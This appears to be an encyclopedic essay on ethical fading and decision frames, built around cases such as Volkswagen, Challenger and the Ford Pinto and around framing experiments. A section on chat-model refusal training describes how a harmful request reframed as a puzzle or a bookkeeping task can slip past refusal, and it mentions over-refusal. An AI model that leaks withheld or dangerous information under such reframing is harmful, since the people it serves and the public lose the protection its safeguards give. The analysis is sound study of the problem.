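# Ethical fading: how the framing of a task hides its moral side, in people and in language models

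## What it means for the moral side of a decision to disappear

Ethical fading is the process by which a person loses sight of the moral side of a decision, so that it plays no part in the choice. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick gave the standard account in 2004. The idea belongs to behavioural ethics, the study of why people do things they would themselves call wrong. On this account, much wrongdoing involves no decision to do wrong. Someone treats a choice as a business, technical or legal matter and never asks whether it is right. Language models show an outwardly similar pattern when they refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when it is presented as a puzzle or an engineering task. Whether the similarity goes any deeper is disputed.

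Volkswagen is a favourite example of ethical fading in people. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. At the Detroit Auto Show in January 2016, a National Public Radio reporter told its chief executive, Matthias Müller, that Americans saw an ethical problem deep inside the company. "Frankly spoken, it was a technical problem," Müller replied, according to NPR's *We Didn't Lie, Volkswagen CEO Says of Emissions Scandal* (2016). He said that Volkswagen had misread American law and that its engineers had reached their targets with software that was not compatible with it. On the suggestion of an ethical problem, he said, "I cannot understand why you say that." *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021) quotes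 this last remark as a case of people failing to consider whether a decision is ethical.

Müller's first answer to NPR shows how he described the affair in public, but very little about what anyone saw while the cheating was going on. When he gave it, he had held the job for three months, was speaking a foreign language, and had regulators to meet that Wednesday. After the broadcast, Volkswagen asked NPR for a second conversation, in which he accepted the violation and apologised.

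The statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department is a better source on this. Volkswagen's software recognised the standard driving pattern of the American test and cut emissions during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that a function of this kind, borrowed from Audi, was pure test-beating and unusable in its current form. That autumn other engineers objected that the device was improper and went to a senior supervisor, who told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked.

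So the people in charge did not lack information, and some of their staff plainly saw something improper. It is harder to tell whether the supervisors saw it as a moral matter. A person can know that something breaks the rules, hide it with care, and still treat it only as a legal risk. A 2014 presentation to one of the supervisors set out the possible fines per vehicle. Even so, Volkswagen is not a clear case of good people who failed to notice.

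### Noticing, judging, intending, acting

Researchers usually describe where fading happens in terms of the four parts of moral conduct that the psychologist James Rest set out in the 1980s. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue (moral sensitivity), judge what would be right (moral judgment), intend to do it over other things they want (moral motivation), and act on that intention (moral character).

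An engineer tuning the Volkswagen software in 2006 notices the moral issue if he sees that the cars will pollute the air other people breathe, and that buyers and regulators will believe something false. He judges it if he concludes that building the software is therefore wrong. He forms the intention to act if he puts that conclusion ahead of the launch date and his own promotion. He acts if he objects, and keeps objecting after his supervisor says no.

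Weak will is a failure at the last step, when the engineer knows what he ought to do, intends to do it, and gives in. Bad values cause a failure in the middle, where he sees the harm but doesn't much mind it, or cares about it less than his bonus. An engineer who fails at the first step, unlike these two, never sees the moral question, so his values don't affect his choice, however good they are. He isn't tempted either, because he sees nothing to be tempted away from. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) explains this in terms of relevance. A person's principles don't enter a decision when he doesn't see its ethical implications, though they would if he did.

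Telling an engineer that the software harms people might change what he does if he had not noticed the harm, but the weak-willed engineer already knows about it. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, a review of how researchers measure moral sensitivity, argues that people can fail at any of the four steps, and that failing at one does not necessarily make someone an unethical person. Moral judgment, which psychologists have studied far more than the other three, accounts for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour. Inside UNI's *The Volkswagen scandal is not an ethical issue* attributes the company's failure to a lack of motivation and courage, and concludes that ethics training would have been useless because it mostly teaches judgment. The plea agreement fits that explanation better than it fits a failure to notice.

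The order of Rest's components is a logical one, and nobody has shown that people go through them in that sequence. Rest and his colleagues acknowledged this in 1999, when they described loops running forwards and backwards between the components. So a person might half-notice a problem, sense that judging it would have unwelcome consequences, and stop looking. This would be self-deception, which means keeping oneself from seeing something one has a motive not to see. Afterwards, it could be very hard to tell from never having noticed the problem.

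Moral awareness here means recognising that a situation raises a moral question. Moral sensitivity is a person's ability to reach that awareness, a distinction that *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"* credits to the management scholar Scott Reynolds. Fading is a failure of awareness on a particular occasion, so it can happen even to someone whose moral sensitivity is good.

Researchers disagree about what counts as moral awareness. Some require only that a person recognize the moral issue. Others, including Rest, also require some feeling for the people affected, and others require that the person give the issue some importance. Jordan recounts a case in which the definition matters. In the 1970s a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed reports on the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank ruptured when another vehicle struck it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. He had photographs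 of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and he voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake when he started the job, but that over time it became "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". This is much closer to fading than anything in the Volkswagen case. Because he still knew that people had died, he may never have lost moral awareness if recognition is enough, but he had lost most of it by Rest's definition.

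### Decision frames

On the fading account, the decision frame pushes the moral side out of view. A decision frame is the kind of decision a person thinks they are making, such as a business, ethical, legal or technical one. (Psychologists also use "framing" in a narrower sense, for describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss.) The notion goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued in 1974 that people make sense of events through frameworks they take for granted and could not fully describe. In the political scientist James March's account of how a frame guides conduct, people faced with a choice compare it to familiar situations, decide what kind of situation it is, and then do what one does in such situations.

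Frames save effort, and nobody could work without them, but they also determine which considerations count as relevant. Once an engineer has classed the emissions limit as a technical target, the relevant questions are whether the car meets it, at what cost and by when. Whether someone is being deceived is also a reasonable question, but this frame leaves it out.

How strong a claim this is depends on whether one person can hold two frames at once. Some business ethicists think managers do so all the time, and that trying to separate business from ethics is both meaningless and harmful. Others hold that one frame dominates. Following Goffman, Rees and colleagues take a middle position, that people may apply several frames to a situation but generally see it through a primary one, which can change with time and circumstance. This compromise is sensible, but under it, finding that someone thought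 of a choice as business does not establish that its moral side had vanished, because it may only have been secondary.

### Bounded ethicality

Fading is one cause of a wider condition called bounded ethicality, the tendency to act against one's own values in systematic ways without being aware of it. The term adapts "bounded rationality", a phrase from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists had assumed that people weigh every option perfectly, and Simon objected that limited information, mental capacity and time prevent this. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then showed that people rely on mental shortcuts, which lead to errors in predictable directions.

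Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, argued further that if such limits distort decisions in general, they should distort moral decisions too. But moral decisions nearly always have consequences for oneself and for others, so the wish to think well of oneself also affects them. The errors therefore tend to protect a view of oneself as moral, competent and deserving.

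Someone who sees himself as moral, competent and deserving believes that he would resist an unfair gain, that he is fit for his role, and that he has earned whatever advantages come with it. He therefore thinks himself immune to conflicts of interest and does not look for them, which leaves him more exposed. Chugh and colleagues accept that people can spot conflicts of interest in the abstract or in other people's affairs, but argue that they have a blind spot for their own. They cite a set of five studies in which about 85 per cent of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer, and kept to that view after the researchers had told them about the bias.

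That result shows that people flatter themselves, but not that a flattering self-image stops them from seeing a moral issue, as the theory requires. For its claim that all this happens outside awareness, the 2005 chapter relied on research into automatic mental processes. Some of that research, particularly the work on social priming, has since replicated poorly in other laboratories.

In *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality*, Chugh and Kern (2016) concede that the original theory of bounded ethicality described the phenomenon better than it explained the psychology behind it. They redefine bounded ethicality as the ordinary processes by which people protect and enhance their view of themselves as ethical, and they accept that these processes can lead to good conduct as well as bad. They also note that a person who decides without moral awareness may still choose what is right.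 At Volkswagen, for example, treating the choice of engine as a technical matter would have done no harm if the cheapest engine had also been clean.

### Refusal in chat models

Refusal training is the part of a chat model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. The developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Later, people, or another model working from written principles, compare alternative replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the network to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers also train their models to reason through a written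 safety policy before answering.

Graders have to discourage both harmful answers and needless refusals. If they reward refusal too freely, the model starts declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on his computer, a problem engineers call over-refusal. Even well-balanced training only adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model refuses the right requests among the training examples, without giving it a rule that defines harm. Those settings might respond to the harm a request would do or to the way harmful requests usually look, and the two can be nearly impossible to tell apart on the training examples.

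A harmful request can be reframed so that it looks like another kind of task while its purpose stays the same. Refusing a request under one description and complying with it under another is called frame-sensitive refusal. For example, a family tells its household AI assistant to keep a surprise party secret from the father. When he asks whether anyone is planning a party, the assistant declines to answer. When he then asks it to sort the week's household spending into categories, it lists balloons, a large cake and the hire of a hall. He wanted the same information both times, but the second request looked like bookkeeping. This pattern becomes a safety problem when the information being withheld is dangerous.

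The assistant may have failed to connect the spending list with the party, or it may have made the connection without this affecting its reply. In a language model, harm recognition means representing or stating that a request would cause harm, which is separate from refusing the request. The difference resembles the one between Rest's first step and the other three, although a model that complies has shown only its output, just as Müller had shown only his answer.

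It remains unclear whether people who see a choice as business or engineering lose awareness of its moral side, or notice it and then find an excuse. It is also unclear whether a model that complies with a reframed request has undergone anything like fading, or whether the new wording fell outside what its safety training had covered, a failure that researchers call mismatched generalization.

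## The view that the moral side drops out of sight

After accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, many people wanted business schools to teach more ethics. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argued that more teaching would not have prevented the scandals. Ethics courses point out the moral side of decisions, on the assumption that executives who see it will be more inclined to do right. But an executive can know the theory and still not use it if the moral side has faded from view when they decide.

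Tenbrunsel and Messick attribute ethical fading to self-deception. A moral choice often sets a person's own interest against a principle. If he sees the conflict clearly, he has to give up either the gain or some of his good opinion of himself. If he doesn't clearly see the moral side, he can take the gain and still sincerely believe that he kept to his principles. They call this an "internal con game". It doesn't require bad values. If anything, a person with high standards has more reason to deceive himself, since he has more to lose by seeing what he is doing.

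Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, gives the example of Ken Lay, Enron's former chief executive. Lay told CNN in 2004 that he had arranged his whole life to avoid ever breaking a law, and that nothing mattered more to him than his integrity. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Moore thinks Lay probably meant what he said. He may have, but someone in his position had good reason to say it even if he didn't believe it.

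### Four causes of self-deception

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that make this kind of self-deception easier: euphemism, the slippery slope, mistaken beliefs about causes, and the limits of one's own point of view.

Euphemisms make what people do sound better. An executive calls illegal accounting "aggressive", an army calls the civilians it kills "collateral damage", and a company calls layoffs "right-sizing", which draws attention to the savings and away from the people out of work. Tenbrunsel and Messick accept that people need metaphors to simplify a complicated world, but they worry about words that hide a harm. They worry more when people treat a description as an explanation, as when a manager says that a department had to go because the firm was right-sizing.

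The slippery slope works through numbing and induction. In numbing, a person who meets the same moral problem every week reproaches himself a little less each time, as the Ford recall coordinator seems to have done with his crash reports. Induction depends on the steps being small. Suppose an accountant counts a sale signed on 2 January as part of December's revenue. The next year she counts one signed on 9 January, which is only a week beyond what she already accepts. If she adds a week every year, by the eighth year she is counting sales from 20 February, which she would have refused to do in the first, because she now compares each sale with the last one she accepted instead of with the rule. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, treats this gradual erosion as the essence of fading and locates it in an organisation's routines. In the 2004 account it is only one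 of four causes, and fading can happen within a single decision.

Mistakes about what caused a harm let people shift responsibility away from themselves. When something goes wrong, observers tend to blame a person and overlook the system around them, partly because it is easier to imagine a person acting differently. If a nurse on a double shift gives the wrong dose, the manager who drew up the rota may blame the nurse's carelessness and not notice that the rota raises a moral question. He also has an interest in seeing it that way. People also judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act, so a house seller who keeps quiet about damp feels less like a liar than one who denies it, and can tell himself that the buyer should have asked.

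The remaining cause is that people can see events only from their own position. A factory owner who tries to imagine what closing the plant will do to his workers imagines how he would feel himself, with his savings and his contacts. Even if he tries hard, he may badly misjudge the harm to them, and most ethical theories ask people to judge the harm they do to others. According to Tenbrunsel and Messick, the self-deception lies in believing that his view is objective.

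### From frame to conduct

In their full sequence, something in the surroundings, such as a monitoring system, sets off self-deception. Self-deception makes the person less likely to see the decision as an ethical one, and he then acts on whatever other frame he has adopted. They based the link between frame and conduct on their own earlier experiments with sanctions.

The theory depends largely on the idea that people apply a moral value only when they see that it is relevant. A man who hates lying doesn't ask himself whether he is lying each time he adds up a column of figures, because he would get little done if he did. If he sees the monthly sales report as arithmetic, his hatred of lying won't affect how he prepares it, even when the method he learned from his predecessor produces a false total. A scrupulous manager and a cynical one could therefore submit the same false report.

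Prentice (2013), in *Teaching Behavioral Ethics*, illustrates ethical fading with a study that J. Scott Armstrong published in 1977. In the scenario, a drug company knows that its most profitable product causes 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, while competitors sell a safe equivalent at the same price. Armstrong asked some participants whether the company could ethically keep selling the drug, and 97 per cent said no. He asked other participants, in 57 groups, to act as the company's board. None of the groups was willing to withdraw the drug, and 80 per cent chose to hire lawyers and lobbyists to keep it on sale. Prentice concludes that the outside judges saw an ethical issue and the directors saw a business decision.

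The contrast is very large, and a difference in personal values can hardly explain it. But Armstrong changed more than the frame. Directors have duties to shareholders, and colleagues who expect them to act on those duties. The directors also had information about the deaths, so they may have seen the moral side clearly and overridden it.

Prentice's other example is closer to real fading. Egil Krogh headed the White House unit known as the Plumbers, whose members broke into a psychiatrist's office looking for material on Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. By Prentice's account, Krogh was so intent on pleasing his superiors that he never applied his own moral judgment. He looked at the break-in as an ethical matter only when prosecutors began to indict people. His motives were loyalty and ambition, and a frame of duty seems to have hidden the moral side of the task. The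 evidence for this, though, is Krogh's own book, published in 2007, more than three decades after the events.

### The should self and the want self

*The Ethical Mirage*, a 2010 paper by Tenbrunsel, Kristina Diekmann, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and Max Bazerman, extended the theory across time. It describes a person as having two competing sets of preferences. An earlier version, quoted in Dent the Future's *Why ethical decisions escape us*, describes the "want self" as emotional, impulsive and hot-headed, and the "should self" as rational, thoughtful and cool-headed. For example, a saleswoman knows she should be honest with her client but also wants to close the deal.

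Which of the two prevails changes over time. Asked a week ahead how she will behave, the saleswoman thinks about her principles and predicts that she will be honest. At the meeting, practical concerns take over. She now asks herself, in the words of Rees and colleagues, "What makes sense for me at this moment?", and the ethical side fades. Afterwards she thinks in terms of principle again and remembers having been more honest than she was.

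This explains why people overestimate how ethical they are. A person's opinion of her own character rests on what she expects to do and what she remembers doing, and the should self shapes both. Her actual conduct could correct that opinion, but she wasn't thinking about ethics when she acted, so she has little evidence against her flattering memory. That memory then shapes her next prediction. The same bias doesn't protect her opinion of other people, whom she knows mostly by what they do.

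Prentice recounts an experiment by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning that fits this last point. Participants predicted that others would give $1.93 on average in a test of generosity and that they themselves would give $2.84. The researchers then told them that people in an earlier study had given $1.53. Participants lowered their estimate for others to $1.66 but did not change their estimate for themselves.

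Other studies compare prediction and conduct directly. In another of Epley and Dunning's, 83 per cent of students predicted they would buy a flower for charity, and 43 per cent did. Charles Hofling and colleagues asked 33 nurses whether they would give a plainly excessive dose of an unapproved medicine if a doctor they didn't know ordered it by telephone. All but two said no. When a caller gave that order to 22 nurses, 21 were prepared to obey. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked young women how they would respond to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. According to the University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are*, 68 per cent predicted they would refuse to answer. When women were asked such questions in what they believed was a real interview, none refused.

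These findings establish that people predict their own conduct badly. They are much weaker evidence of fading, because none of the comparisons established what participants noticed at the time. The women in the interview were doing nothing wrong, and Prentice mentions that those who imagined it expected to be angry, whereas those who experienced it tended to be afraid. A frightened applicant who answers politely still knows that the interviewer is behaving badly. The nurses may have believed that obeying the doctor was their duty, and a student who walked past the flowers may have wanted the money more.

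People sometimes behave more morally than they predict. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which people who had the chance to cheat on a mathematics task cheated significantly less than a separate group predicted they themselves would. The people who could actually cheat also showed more bodily arousal, which statistically accounted for the difference. This result doesn't fit the three-phase model well, because the moment of action seems to have made the moral side more vivid. The model probably holds when people are calm or busy with something else, and fails when the temptation itself alarms them.

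For the memory phase, Prentice reports that people asked to review their moral lives tend to place their bad deeds long ago and their good ones recently, so that they seem to have improved. *The Ethical Mirage* links selective memory with higher self-esteem and less depression, which would explain why people keep it up. But if memory is self-serving in this way, some of the evidence that the theory's supporters favour is in doubt. Krogh's statement that he never saw it as an ethical question, for example, is just what a should self might say in retrospect.

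### At the negotiating table

Rees and colleagues applied the idea to negotiation, where researchers had usually assumed that people lie on purpose. Earlier studies had linked nine features of negotiations to unethical conduct, and Rees and colleagues asked whether fading might explain each link.

Tenbrunsel found in 1998 that negotiators with a chance of winning $100 misrepresented their information more than those with a chance of winning $1. Other researchers took this as support for a rational calculation, in which a bigger prize justifies a bigger lie. On the fading account, negotiators focus on themselves when the prize is large, so they care less about the other side and are less likely to see anything ethical to consider. Competition may work in a similar way. Negotiators who see the encounter as a fight use more unethical tactics, perhaps to avoid being exploited, or perhaps because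 they are too focused on winning to think about much else. Anonymity helps deliberate liars by removing the fear of exposure, but it also makes the other party more remote, which could weaken negotiators' empathy without their deciding anything.

When someone hires an agent, such as a lawyer or broker, to speak for them, each can regard the ethics as the other's business. Neeru Paharia and colleagues found that observers are less outraged when an organisation acts unethically through a third party. Rees and colleagues suggest that an organisation has less reason to notice the ethical problem if nobody objects. They also cite a survey of 100 organisations in which many said they intentionally used intermediaries abroad to avoid taking part in corruption directly, so those organisations knew what they were avoiding.

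The findings on power are harder to explain as pure calculation. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues had participants divide resources with someone who had more or less ability to resist. Participants became more selfish as their power grew, until they held 90 per cent of it. When the other person had no power at all, they gave more, although a calculating participant would have given least. The researchers found that the other person's helplessness evoked a feeling of social responsibility, so how participants saw the situation clearly affected what they did. Rees and colleagues infer that the ethical side had faded for participants with 90 per cent of the power. That is plausible, but those participants could also have known they were being greedy and felt it was acceptable because the other person could still retaliate.

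For all these features, the fading explanation reinterprets experiments that others ran for other purposes. A lie told for $100 looks the same whether or not the liar noticed a moral question. Rees and colleagues are tentative themselves, writing that fading "may" explain the findings and beginning a list of further research with the words "Assuming that the assertions we have proposed are confirmed". The idea's flexibility is also a little worrying. Taya Cohen and colleagues found that groups lie more than individuals when they have certain information and less when they don't, and explained this as strategy. Rees and colleagues offer fading as an alternative without explaining why it would make groups lie more in one case and less in the other. Since fading can be used to explain either result, it needs a separate test of whether people lost sight of the moral question.

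It can also be unclear which values a negotiator has deviated from. Many people regard bluffing as a normal part of negotiating, and Rees and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as unethical in a negotiation. A negotiator who has thought about bluffing and finds it acceptable hasn't experienced ethical fading.

### Motivated and unmotivated fading

A person can miss the moral side of a task for two reasons. In motivated fading, he has something to gain by not seeing it. In unmotivated fading, his attention is elsewhere, as when someone looking for a taxi walks past a friend without noticing.

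The literature tends to conflate two explanations of ethical fading, inattention and self-deception. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, a University of Texas glossary entry, says that people miss an ethical issue because they are concentrating on profit or winning, and then that they miss it because they deceive themselves. Bazerman gives both explanations in one interview, Gallup's *Evaluating Your Business Ethics*. He says that a person making a decision is "focusing on other aspects of the problem", whereas a flattering memory "allows us to live with ourselves". Part of the confusion goes back to 2004, when Tenbrunsel and Messick defined self-deception as being unaware of the processes that lead people to their opinions. Nobody is aware of most of those processes, so the definition covers simple inattention as well as hiding something from oneself. They also grant that it is an open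 question whether self-deception is conscious.

Their four causes differ in whether they need a motive. Self-serving judgments about who is to blame need one, but being confined to one's own point of view and sliding by very small steps do not. Euphemism can occur with or without a motive. Whoever coined "right-sizing" may have wanted to hide the layoffs, but a trainee who learns it as the ordinary word for them has no such aim.

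In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, published in the same journal issue as Tenbrunsel and Messick's paper, Moore and Loewenstein (2004) show how fading could happen without any motive to hide anything. They argue that self-interest affects people automatically and often unconsciously, while understanding one's obligations to others usually takes thought. A person in a hurry may therefore act on self-interest before the obligation comes to mind.

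The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and the evidence is divided. If fading is only inattention, it should occur even in people who gain nothing by it, such as a salaried clerk applying a cruel rule to strangers. It should also shrink when people have time to think. Mary Kern and Dolly Chugh found a pattern like this in a study that Rees and colleagues cite. Negotiators facing a loss were more likely to lie and seek inside information than those facing a gain, but only under time pressure.

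Motivated fading should occur only when people have something at stake, and extra time may not prevent it, since they can spend that time looking for reassurance. Moore recounts that in the mid-2000s, private detectives working for Hewlett-Packard impersonated board members to get their telephone records. Senior officials kept asking the legal department whether this was lawful until they heard that it was not technically illegal, and then they treated that answer as final.

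Explanations based on attention and on motive differ most over people who care about ethics. If people missed the moral side only because their attention was elsewhere, those who care most about ethics should notice it most often. Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin found that shoppers ask for too little information about how ethically a product they want was made, even when that information is important to them. This is hard to explain without a motive, such as avoiding the discomfort that reading about child labour would cause a shopper who cares about it.

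Motivated fading poses its own problem, which philosophers noticed long before psychologists did. To hide something from himself, a person must in some sense know it is there. In 1979, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim looked for this state by playing people recordings of voices, including their own. Participants sometimes failed to recognise their own voice, yet their skin's electrical response was the same as when they did. Most later studies show people steering their attention and, Moore notes, aren't designed to show that someone holds two contradictory beliefs. Steering attention requires only a suspicion that there is something unpleasant to find.

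A trader whom Rees and colleagues quote on the fund of the swindler Bernard Madoff seems to have had such a suspicion. He and his colleagues knew that the fund's steady gains were statistically impossible, and wondered how Madoff did it. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," he told *Fortune*. Rees and colleagues present this as a case of the ethical side fading from awareness. In *Behavioral Ethics*, Bazerman and Gino (2012) describe a seller who saw selling the fund as an investment decision and never thought about ethics, which would be unmotivated fading. But the trader had begun to wonder before he stopped himself, so he had already noticed something.

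## Experiments that compare business and ethical frames

Krogh and Müller gave their accounts of how they had seen events only after those events had become scandals. An experimenter can influence how people see a choice before they make it, and then record what they do. Few researchers have tried this with business and ethical frames. The earliest research used a weaker method, asking people how they saw a choice and comparing their answers with their conduct.

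### Weak penalties

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation in social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, the selfish choice always benefits the individual more, always harms other people, and does more total harm than it brings in profit (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002, *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*). Suppose a factory owner saves $10,000 a month by switching off the exhaust filters, and the smoke costs each of five neighbours $4,000. The owner gains, but the six together lose $10,000. Cooperating means leaving the filters on.

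One scenario in Tenbrunsel and Messick's 1999 research concerned possible legislation to limit an industry's toxic gas emissions. In the first two studies, people cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under none. The researchers also examined what type of decision participants thought they were making, and sanctions seemed to move them from seeing it as an ethical decision towards seeing it as a business one.

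They explained this with a two-step model. People first infer from the presence of a penalty what kind of decision they face, and this determines whether they weigh its size. An owner who thinks of pollution as wrong leaves the filters on without working out the expected fine. If the government announces a $20,000 fine and a one-in-twenty chance of inspection, he may start to calculate, and he will find an expected cost of $1,000 against a saving of $10,000. If the fine were large enough, the expected cost would exceed the saving and he would keep the filters on. A weak fine removes his moral reason to use them without giving him a financial one. Similarly, parents at a group of Israeli day-care centres came later after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The third study's results fit the model's claim about when people weigh the penalty.

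Of all the experiments on business and ethical frames, these come closest to showing people losing sight of the moral side of a decision. Participants who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than those who faced none, and were less likely to see the choice as an ethical decision. But participants reported how they saw the decision by choosing a label. In the emissions scenario, 96 per cent chose "business" or "ethical", although they could also have chosen legal, environmental or personal, or written in something else. Someone who has to pick one label may pick "business" while knowing that the smoke hurts people.

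### Ninety-four per cent against forty-four

In one reported result, more than 94 per cent of people who saw a decision through an ethical frame behaved ethically, against about 44 per cent of those who saw the same decision through a business frame. The figures appear to come from *Launching Into Unethical Behavior* (2011), Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's article on the Challenger disaster, as quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business*. The quoted passage opens with "We found" but doesn't identify the study. It is most likely the 1999 research, in which participants who reported using an ethical frame cooperated more.

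If participants chose their own frames, the fifty-point gap in cooperation between those who saw an ethical decision and those who saw a business decision can't show that frames cause conduct. Suppose, using invented group sizes that fit the percentages, that 36 people out of 100 call the decision ethical and 34 of them cooperate, while 64 call it a business decision and 28 of them cooperate. Of the 38 people who did not cooperate, 36, or about 95 per cent, called it a business decision. Perhaps the business frame led them to pollute. Perhaps they wanted to pollute and found "business" the more comfortable description, or perhaps people who care more about the environment both see more ethical issues and cooperate more. Rees and colleagues, including Tenbrunsel herself, later made this criticism and called such evidence of causation relatively weak.

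Of the people who saw the decision as a business one, 44 per cent still behaved ethically. According to Rees and colleagues, the 1999 paper acknowledged that some people with a business frame acted well and some with an ethical frame acted badly. If a business frame fully hid the moral side, that 44 per cent would have needed some other reason to cooperate.

### The "management decision" on Challenger

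Bazerman and Tenbrunsel used the figures to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had recommended against launching. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the engineers had no flight experience with them below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. NASA officials objected to the recommendation, and one said he was appalled by it.

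Thiokol's people then left the conference call to talk privately. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation against flying, changed his position. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. In a passage quoted by The Dish, Tenbrunsel argues that calling it a "management decision" helped people lose sight of the ethical issue, which was saving lives.

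The phrase fits the theory, but Lund gave the Commission another explanation. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the rockets were ready to fly. That evening its staff were trying to prove that the rockets would fail, and they couldn't. Lund said he noticed this reversal only days later. He and Mason remembered the final discussion as an unemotional, rational one about the engineering facts. The hat that Lund took off also stood for engineering, not ethics. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, talked about soot, grease and the stiffness of cold rubber, and following this technical argument would have kept the crew alive. None of the testimony settles what the managers were thinking about the astronauts, so the case illustrates fading but can't count as evidence for it.

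### Money, losses and haste

Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2013), in *Seeing green*, tried to induce a business frame indirectly through priming, which means exposing people to a cue meant to affect what they do next without their connecting the two. In four studies, participants exposed to money cues expressed more unethical intentions than a control group and were more likely to adopt a business frame. The frame statistically accounted for the increase in unethical intentions and behaviour.

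These studies improve on the 1999 work because the researchers controlled the cue, but they still measured the frame rather than controlling it. The cue is also doubtful, since larger repeat studies of money priming have mostly found effects close to zero. This doesn't prove these four studies wrong, but it's a reason not to rely much on them until someone repeats them with many more people.

Kern and Chugh's 2009 paper *Bounded Ethicality*, which reported the finding on time pressure, used "frame" in the narrower sense of gains and losses. They described the same odds to some people as a 25 per cent chance of gaining something and to others as a 75 per cent chance of losing it. In one experiment, 55 students imagined that they wanted to buy a competitor's firm and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to hire a consultant to get inside information about it. The loss group averaged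 4.66 and the gain group 3.77. Researchers usually judge such a gap by its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference, and by convention count a value under 0.05 as a finding. Kern and Chugh reported a different statistic, but their numbers give a p-value of about 0.052, just above that cutoff.

In Kern and Chugh's next experiment, 92 part-time MBA students negotiated the sale of a family property in pairs. The sellers would part with it only for tasteful use. The buyers' agents represented a developer of high-rise hotels and had been told not to reveal this. Kern and Chugh described the agents' commission to some as a likely loss and to others as a possible gain. In the loss group, 65 per cent lied about the intended use, compared with 33 per cent in the gain group.

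The agents in the loss group also rated themselves as less honest right after the exercise, and admitted to more misrepresentation. This makes their lies hard to explain by ethical fading. The theory allows people to see the ethics again afterwards, but it also predicts that they will remember their own conduct as better than it was.

In the last experiment, 93 people imagined selling a stereo before a trip and rated how likely they would be to invent a rival offer. Kern and Chugh told half of them to answer on instinct and half to take their time. Among those who hurried, the loss group averaged 5.46 and the gain group 3.88. Among those who took their time, the two groups did not differ reliably. The slower participants took 13.3 seconds on average, against 10.2 for the others, which seems very little extra time for recalling a moral principle. In a separate check with 162 people, timing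 instructions alone made no difference to ethical choices.

These results are compatible with an explanation that Kern and Chugh start from, that people will go further to avoid a loss than to secure a gain of the same size. Everyone in these experiments was buying or selling something, whichever wording they read. So the results concern how hard people fight for a deal, and they provide little evidence about what happens when someone classes a decision as business.

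### Assigning the frame

In *It's Just Business*, Rees and colleagues assigned business and ethical frames directly to compare them. For their first experiment, they recruited 219 people online and paid them 60 cents each. Some watched a one-minute advertisement for a large tablet screen, promoted as a way to make workplaces more productive. Others watched an advertisement from the same company that showed a woman using technology to help children communicate and encouraged viewers to think about how they could do good for others. A third group saw people using smartphones in social settings, and a control group saw no film.

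Everyone then played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Each participant had $87 to divide and had to state the size of the pot along with the offer. The recipient supposedly knew only that the pot held between $5 and $90. Rees and colleagues measured unethical behaviour by how much participants understated the pot. They told participants that the money and the other player were hypothetical.

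People who saw the workplace advertisement understated the pot by $15.25 on average, while those who saw the children's advertisement understated it by $5.76 (p = 0.03). When Rees and colleagues asked participants what mindset the advertisement had put them in, 95 per cent of the first group answered business and 91 per cent of the second answered ethical.

Behaviour was very uneven, which the averages don't show. In the business group, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differed, was $27.54, nearly twice the average. Since nobody could plausibly overstate the pot by more than $3, a spread this wide means that most people probably told the truth or something near it, and a few told large lies. Someone who reports $20 instead of $87 adds $67 to the group's total understatement. The business group had a little over fifty people, so seven or eight extra liars of this sort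 would account for the whole difference between the two frames.

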